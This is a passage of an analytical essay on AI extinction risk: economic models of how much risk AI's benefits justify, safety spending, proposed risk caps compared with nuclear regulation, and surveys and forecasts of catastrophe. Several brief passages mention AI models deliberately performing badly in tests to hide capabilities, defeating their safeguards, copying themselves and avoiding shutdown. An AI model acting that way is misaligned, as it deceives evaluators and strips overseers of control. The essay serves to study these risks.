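where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average and ū is a constant that he chooses so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. The table gives his results for a yearly risk of 1%.

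| Curvature γ | Utility (6 today) | Upper limit of utility | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln(c) | None | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The logarithmic planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a rise in living standards about as large as the gap between the poorest countries and the United States. The other two planners stop within five years because their utility is bounded. When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk x only if (1 − x) × 7 is greater than 6, so x must be below 14%. When γ is 3, the limit is 8%. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.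 Jones finds that unappealing, and most economists use a γ above 1.

If the yearly risk is 2%, none of the three planners switches AI on, because 6 × 2% is more than 10%. This result is sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. In a later paper, Jones puts average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption rather than 6. At that value, the logarithmic planner would run AI for five years at the 2% risk and accept a total risk of almost 10%.

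The assumed growth rate matters just as much. At 5% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner who values a year of life at six years' consumption would never start. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) now expects growth to speed up slowly, because the tasks that AI can't yet do will hold back the rest. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. He warns that the harms could come before the gains, since damage to one essential part of an economy can be very costly.

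The case for running AI is also weaker if the economy can grow without it. Jones's first model has no growth once AI is off. TomHoulden's forum post "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extends the model to allow 2% growth a year without AI. With that change, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the planner no longer starts AI at all.

The choice also depends on income. If γ is 2, someone with half the average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%.

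Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction when curvature is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. (Their text gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as a probability of 0.0028.) Their limits are lower than Jones's mostly because they assume people are already much better off. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which they set utility to zero. When curvature is 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years' consumption. Jones's limits are more believable because he fitted his utility function to what people pay to avoid danger.

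### When AI also saves lives

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), an account of Jones's recent work by his journal's managing editor, suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than faster growth.

Jones's second model includes this possibility. The planner now either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

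| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the cautious planners, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units", so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. His planner discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, which makes the future worth about 50 years of present life (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015). A 25% risk of losing those 67 years leaves an expected 50, so a planner who places no value on extra consumption would accept a risk up to that level. Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from the same kind of comparison, with a much larger gain in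 lifespan and no discounting.

But the gain in Jones's model comes from having more people alive. His planner adds up everyone's welfare at each moment, and he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a larger population. If births fell by as much as deaths, the population would be the same as without the new medicine, and the limits for 10% growth would fall back to 4.9% and 1.9%. The higher limits do apply if the planner counts only people now alive and discounts their future by 1% a year.

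In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain why someone who cares about her descendants would treat the risk of her own death differently from the risk of human extinction. For a selfish person, a 1% chance of dying is equally bad whether everyone else survives or dies too. A person who cares about her family line can partly make up for her own death by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. In their model, if births exactly replace deaths, the family's calculation depends on the risk of extinction but not on ordinary mortality. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse than the same number of ordinary deaths, and that counting it as worse could lower his limits.

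In his model, caring more about the future lowers the limit on acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also saves lives. With infinite consumption but no medical gains, a lower discount rate reduces the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and the limit approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer and the population keeps growing.

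That 91% depends on the choice being now or never. If safer AI could provide the same medicine fifty years later, Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety far ahead of speed would apply.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later work assumes that AI will be built and considers how much to pay to make it safer. The work relies on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

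Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, or $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans. In his 2026 talk, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety, a third of 1% of US GDP. That spending comes to about $290 per American and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.003 percentage points.

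It is much less certain that spending could achieve that. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. He chose these figures for illustration. With them, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

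| Change to the assumptions | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people equal in number to those now alive also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

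These recommendations appear too high because of a mistake in the units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth only about $33,000. Jones himself estimates that removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person. The model values a life in years of income but measures spending in ten-year periods, so in effect it compares the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one.

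With the costs counted in full and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero. The first $100 billion would lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, a third of the reduction needed to justify the cost. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, which is within the range of median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

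There can therefore still be a strong case for spending after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the research more effective than Jones assumed. Early spending could plausibly be more effective, since a few good ideas might achieve much more per dollar than a programme that used a tenth of the economy. It would also be hard to find enough capable researchers to spend trillions of dollars a year on.

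Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is weaker evidence. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and he suggests that reducing the risk from AI may justify giving up at least as much. But he accepts that nobody showed 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home during the pandemic were also partly protecting themselves, whereas staying at home wouldn't reduce anyone's own risk from AI.

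### Later generations and people with no say

The spending model counts only living Americans. If it also counted an equal number of future people, each with a full life ahead, the value of survival would triple. Spending nearly 3% of GDP a year would then be worthwhile even at a 1% risk of extinction, with the costs counted properly. Counting the other 96% of people now alive would also strengthen the case for spending, since a programme that protected Americans from extinction would protect everyone.

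Models that do include the future often discount it heavily. With a curvature of 1.5, 30% growth and 3% discounting, Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse a 0.3% risk of extinction today but accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. Both results follow from the discount rate, which makes everything after the 196th year worth only about 0.3% of the total.

The planner in all these models also bears all the harm from a bad decision, and real developers don't. If a project at a company with 5,000 employees adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion for Americans as a whole but only $50 million for the employees. Jones suggests considering a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Growiec and Prettner add that the few politicians and executives who make these decisions may be much less afraid of risk than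 most people. Competition makes this worse. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the developers most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals' carelessness have the strongest reason to race.

### Learning about the risk before taking it

Jones's first planner knows the yearly risk and chooses in advance how long to run AI. Suppose instead that γ is 2 and a planner knows only that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, so if she had to decide immediately, she would never switch AI on. If she could first learn the true risk through research, she would still refuse at 3.5%, but at 0.5% she would run AI for 11 years, tripling everyone's consumption at a total risk of about 5%.

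Delaying AI can also make it safer. TomHoulden modelled a six-month pause that cut a 1% yearly risk by a tenth or a twentieth, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. In most of his cases, the delay lost slightly more value than the added safety gained. The pause helped only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by a tenth. The gains then reached 3.3% of the future's value, while losses in the other cases were around 0.4%. He also modelled longer pauses, and in 2025 he corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases where they were worthwhile.

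People may lose less by waiting than these models suggest if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing power quadruples every year. If the company started a year late, it could follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his main scenario, the company reduces this to 8% by doing only safety research at first and then repeating its planned development. Its customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If safety research is as productive as he estimates from the group's judgements, customers lose only 4.1% under a plan that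 starts with 7.5 months of research. However, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

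## The view that the risk must be capped whatever the benefit

In the calculations so far, a larger benefit can justify a larger danger. Some people think this reasoning is wrong when the danger is that everyone dies. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a lifting bridge and asks his passengers whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so they refuse.

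Häggström sees three differences between the driver and a company about to release a powerful AI system: nobody knows the probability of disaster from AI, far more lives are at stake, and the driver, unlike the company, asked first. He thinks all three give the company more reason to hold back. But the larger stakes are also a reason to release the system, since AI might save a great many lives, while the jump saves only five minutes.

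In its strict form, the view is that nobody may impose more than a small chance of mass death on other people, however large the expected gain. Häggström doesn't go quite that far, and won't say how large a benefit would justify a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. But he puts the present risk at 10% or more, and thinks it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful systems without a meaningful guarantee that they won't kill everyone.

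### Consent, second chances and harm to other people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI companies are playing Russian roulette "with every human being on earth" and that governments fail in their duty by allowing it (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In the ordinary game, a player who loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head has at least chosen to take the risk.

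It is hard to say what consent would require here. If everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. If a majority could decide, the minority would have no way to opt out, and Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that this isn't informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2026 he set the minimum at consent from a solid majority of the world's population. But an argument from consent doesn't support a fixed cap, because it would permit even a 10% risk if enough people agreed.

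The permanence of extinction also supports a cap. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. This matters most when estimates are unreliable. Suppose a company calculates a 1% risk, and such calculations are right half the time and ten times too low the other half. The average risk is then 5.5%. If the company launches to find out which case it is in, a catastrophe may leave it no chance to act on what it learns.

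Supporters of a cap also hold that benefits to some people don't justify the deaths of others. Firing a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger is seriously wrong, even if every shot raises a million dollars for a hospital. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

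The comparison with the stranger is imperfect, because the people AI might kill are also the people it might help. If a launch raised everyone's life expectancy, we could hardly say that anyone had been sacrificed for someone else. But the gains would be uneven, and a launch could be a good gamble for a woman of 80 but a bad one for her healthy grandson. The company's owners would profit either way. The grandson has the strongest complaint, especially if he would have refused the gamble.

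Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people put others at risk all the time. A man driving to work may run someone over, and a conversation can pass on the flu. This is a good objection to a ban on all risk, but a cap permits small risks. Häggström wouldn't object to an AI system with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since he thinks he runs a bigger risk of setting off a global catastrophe each time he crosses a street. Decker's examples still show that supporters of a cap have to choose a number and defend it.

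Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it, and on research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They hardly need a cap on risk to reject building it now, because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone, and they could reject that on most of the earlier models too. A cap makes more difference to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects enormous benefits.

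### How engineers limit the risk of mass death

Safety engineers already have to decide how much risk of death a power station or chemical plant may impose. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a cooling pump breaks down once in 100 years, its backup fails to start one time in 1,000, and the containment building then leaks one time in 100. The plant would release radiation by this route once in 10 million years on average (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year). Analysts then estimate how many people each release would harm, given the wind and where people live, and add up the expected harm from all the routes.

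Multiplying in this way works only if the failures are independent. An earthquake could disable both the pump and its backup, so analysts also look for causes that several failures share. An AI system that tried to defeat its safeguards could likewise cause all of them to fail at once.

Regulators compare the results with limits. The table gives the limits of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), from a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

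| Event | Unacceptable above this yearly chance | Inspectors stop seeking improvements below this yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents at one site killing 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The limits are stricter for accidents that do more harm. ONR tolerates accidents that give someone outside the site a radiation dose of up to 1 millisievert as often as once a year, but tolerates those giving more than 1,000 millisieverts at most once in 10,000 years. In other industries, engineers often draw the limit as a curve of frequency against number of deaths. Nicholls (2020) notes that the published limits cover all hazards together, so any single hazard can account for only part of the permitted risk.

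ONR calls a risk between the two levels in the table "tolerable", which it distinguishes from acceptable. People put up with such a risk because the activity benefits them, and they expect the operator to keep reducing it. The operator must bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the added safety. This duty also applies to risks far below the upper limit. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million and would prevent one expected death, valued at $10 million. An economist comparing costs with benefits would reject it, but a regulator using the British test might well insist on it.

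Even so, regulators don't treat caps on risk as absolute. Most of ONR's numerical limits are guidance for inspectors, and the law imposes only the duty to reduce risk. ONR may also let a plant run above the upper limit in exceptional circumstances. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* a policy of not forcing major industrial sites, such as chemical plants, to reduce risks that matter only because many people could die at once.

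### A 10% estimate beside those limits

To compare a forecast about AI with these limits, we need to turn it into a yearly rate. The estimate in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* covers ten years. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the danger is constant. That is about ten times ONR's upper limit for a worker and 100 times its limit for a member of the public. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, and this yearly rate is about 1,000 times what ONR would tolerate for accidents that kill 100.

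Russell proposes a much stricter limit for extinction. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people would accept a risk closer to one in 100 million a year, comparable to the risk from asteroids. He cited no survey to support this. Ord's estimate of the total natural risk works out at one in a million a year, about a hundred times Russell's limit.

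In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in 10 million a year as the tolerable risk of a nuclear meltdown and infers that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". That multiple is right for a 10% risk spread evenly over a century. If the 10% applies to the next decade, the multiple is between one million and ten million.

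Russell's limit is lax by one measure, though it may look extreme. If ONR's limit for 100 deaths were lowered in proportion as the death toll rose, the limit for killing everyone would be about one in 8 trillion a year. Russell's limit is some 80,000 times higher and would still allow 82 expected deaths a year. Nobody could show that a new technology met the one-in-8-trillion limit, and there would be little point in trying while asteroids posed a greater risk.

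The 10% is also a different sort of number from ONR's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, though almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. ONR, however, wants nuclear operators to demonstrate safety more rigorously when less is known about a serious hazard.

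A cap also has to cover all releases together. Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's 2% "Faust parameter" separately to each new model from each company. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

### Asking developers for a number

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk of a powerful AI system before they launch it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that such a system escapes human control. The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist involved in the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Some scientists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Compton later said he had approved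 the test after calculating the odds of this to be slightly less than one in three million.

Häggström finds the precedent less reassuring. Three physicists studied the danger and judged ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The test went ahead anyway. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed.

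Tegmark puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. He hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, governments would have the political will to agree on safety rules. But Russell said in his testimony that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction from AI, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. The bomb's designers, by contrast, could apply known physics to a single explosion. A company might also use a poorly calculated 1% to justify a launch.

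Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* describes Russell's proposal that a company should have to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell set two conditions for AI as capable as people: scientists must be convinced that it can be made safe, and the public must broadly accept it. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

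The laboratories' safety frameworks have mostly based restrictions on what a model can do instead of on the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action. The highest of the four ratings determined what the company could do with the model. The framework set no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. In August 2025, Häggström described Anthropic's and Google's frameworks as similar.

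Triggers have a practical advantage over caps because a company can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network. It could never confirm a one-in-100-million risk by trial alone, since it would need about 300 million launches without a disaster to be 95% confident. But a capability rating doesn't measure how likely a system is to do what it can do, so someone would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each level of capability to turn a cap into a trigger.

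Häggström thinks the tests are inadequate. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a model may deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do. In its 2025 update, OpenAI listed such concealment among the abilities it was still learning to test for. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe, which is reckless if it might be very good at manipulating people. These problems give a supporter of a cap reason to assume the risk is too high until a developer shows otherwise.

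### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom's main reply is that people die without superintelligence too. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person who declines to play loses nothing, whereas all of us are already going to die. About 62 million people, or 0.76% of the world's population, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. By the same arithmetic, the 0.1-point reduction that Gowers used as an example would justify a delay of about seven weeks.

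The sum depends on several assumptions, and most changes to them make waiting easier to justify:

| Change to the assumptions | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points |
| A launch now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, including the people it was meant to save | 0.7 points |
| Superintelligence prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
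| An equal number of future people also count | 0.38 points |
| Superintelligence only postpones each death by 10 years, and losses are counted in years of life | 0.15 points |

In the last row, someone who dies during the delay loses 10 years, while someone killed by AI loses about 50, which is the 40 years the average person has left plus the extra 10.

A defender of a cap could accept any of these figures and still reject the calculation, because it treats a death from old age as equal to a death that a developer causes. On this view, it is worse for a company to launch an AI that kills people who never agreed to the risk than to wait and fail to save people from diseases it didn't give them. Many defenders would add that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. The distinction between killing and failing to save is widely accepted, but it would be little comfort to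 a cancer patient dying during the delay.

The two sides can agree to delay for a long time before their disagreement matters. When the risk is 20%, a year's delay saves lives on balance if safety research removes just 3% of that risk. The next table compares three rules for when to launch, starting from a 20% risk. Under the first, people launch once another year of waiting is expected to lose more lives than it saves, assuming that superintelligence prevents all deaths.

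| Fall in risk each year | Wait that minimises deaths | Wait under a 1% cap | Wait under a cap of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years, to a risk of 7% | 29 years | 160 years |
| 50% | 4 years, to a risk of 1.25% | 5 years | 25 years |
| 90% | 2 years, to a risk of 0.2% | 2 years | 8 years |

If safety research is fast, a 1% cap sacrifices little or nothing. If it is slow, no one now alive would live to see superintelligence under Russell's limit, and about 1.8 billion people would die during the wait even under the 1% cap. The level of the cap therefore matters a great deal, but its supporters have said little about why it should be one in 100 million rather than one in 10,000.

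Breaking into an old nuclear waste store to clean it up can raise the risk for a while, but leaving it alone might be worse in the end. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, accepts a period of higher risk if the operator justifies it, monitors the plant closely and considers how to recover control if something goes wrong. The operator can't rely only on the danger being brief, or on averaging it over many years. Bostrom could describe the launch of superintelligence as such a period, but it would fail the most important condition, because a developer that had lost control of a superintelligence would probably have no way to regain it.

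A cap can also backfire if only careful developers obey it. Suppose a company thinks its own system would carry a 5% risk, and that a rival will launch one with a 20% risk if it stops. A strict cap would still require it to stop, which would put everyone in more danger if it is right. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, attributed similar reasoning to the company. Coxon said it was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

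Häggström thinks such beliefs explain the race but do not excuse it, since several companies were founded out of distrust of the others. The cap restrains nobody if each company exempts itself. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop, but that investors would remove any who stopped alone. He therefore addresses his demand to governments, which could impose the same limit on every company at once.

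## How the probability of catastrophe is estimated

Applying a cap on risk or calculating expected value requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no such records for superintelligence. Researchers instead ask people or AI systems for their judgement, or split the question into smaller ones that may be easier to judge.

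### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is the one Katja Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023. They wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Grace had led similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, and she led another in 2024. She explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Grace and colleagues worded the question about extinction in three ways and gave each version to a different random group.

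| Event whose probability researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than destruction by AI in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high as the group asked about AI in general. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory estimates, but random groups should give roughly consistent answers. The estimates probably differed because describing how a disaster could happen makes it easier to imagine.

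Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5%. Either most researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. Wording had a larger effect on dates. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. An occupation is a collection of tasks, but when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116.

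The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The median of 5% therefore describes a typical respondent but does not show how widely respondents disagreed.

The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. If the 85% who ignored the invitation would all have said 1%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 3% instead of 16%. This assumption is extreme, since most people who ignore surveys are probably just busy.

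Estimates can vary much more between groups than between wordings of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard event where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general question. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already.

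A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the question promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team argued in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats are not researchers' main worry. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she may think is certain.

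People's opinions about AI policy don't reveal how likely they think catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Such opinions also depend on how valuable people think AI is, so someone who puts the risk at 2% might agree with the majority while someone who puts it at 20% might not.

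Researchers who build AI don't necessarily know much about the arguments for catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun. It also reports a survey of 111 AI experts, designed to help explain such differences. Only 21% of them had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

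### Forecasting tournaments

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of forecasting short-run events, mostly in politics and economics. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on various dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, then read the arguments of other teams. The table gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100.

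| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' figures are about six and eight times as high. Individuals differed far more, and the middle 90% of their nonzero estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Only a few people answered zero.

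The organisers could pay participants for accurate answers to questions that would be resolved within a few years, but nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. They instead rewarded participants for correctly predicting other people's answers to the long-term questions. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but those who are good at predicting the consensus may not be any better at forecasting what will happen.

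Months of debate left the two groups almost as far apart as before. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intense version that the organisers then tried with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, making forecasts and talking by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group at 20%.

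The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to such a question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups agreed much more about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about whether it would destroy humanity this century. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing over the next thousand years.

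Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests, and the superforecasters did so by more.

The Olympiad result is some reason to trust the specialists more. Giving both groups equal weight would put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1.7%. The specialists' forecast gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the other group's did, so their weight should rise from 50% to 79%, and the combined estimate to 2.4%. But this update treats a good forecast about mathematics as evidence of good judgement about extinction. The organisers compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk and found no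 clear relationship.

Worrying about AI doesn't seem to make people bad at short-term forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions from a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly right.

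Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress, collected in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. As in the XPT, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

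| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The second row applies to readers who think AI is already more than a capable assistant. It implies a yearly risk of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% from then until 2100. The risk falls, as Ord hopes, but if it stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of going a thousand years without such a catastrophe. The yearly figures are rough inferences, because the median answers for different dates may come from different people.

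The forecasters reasoned that faster progress raises the risk because governments and everyone else have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

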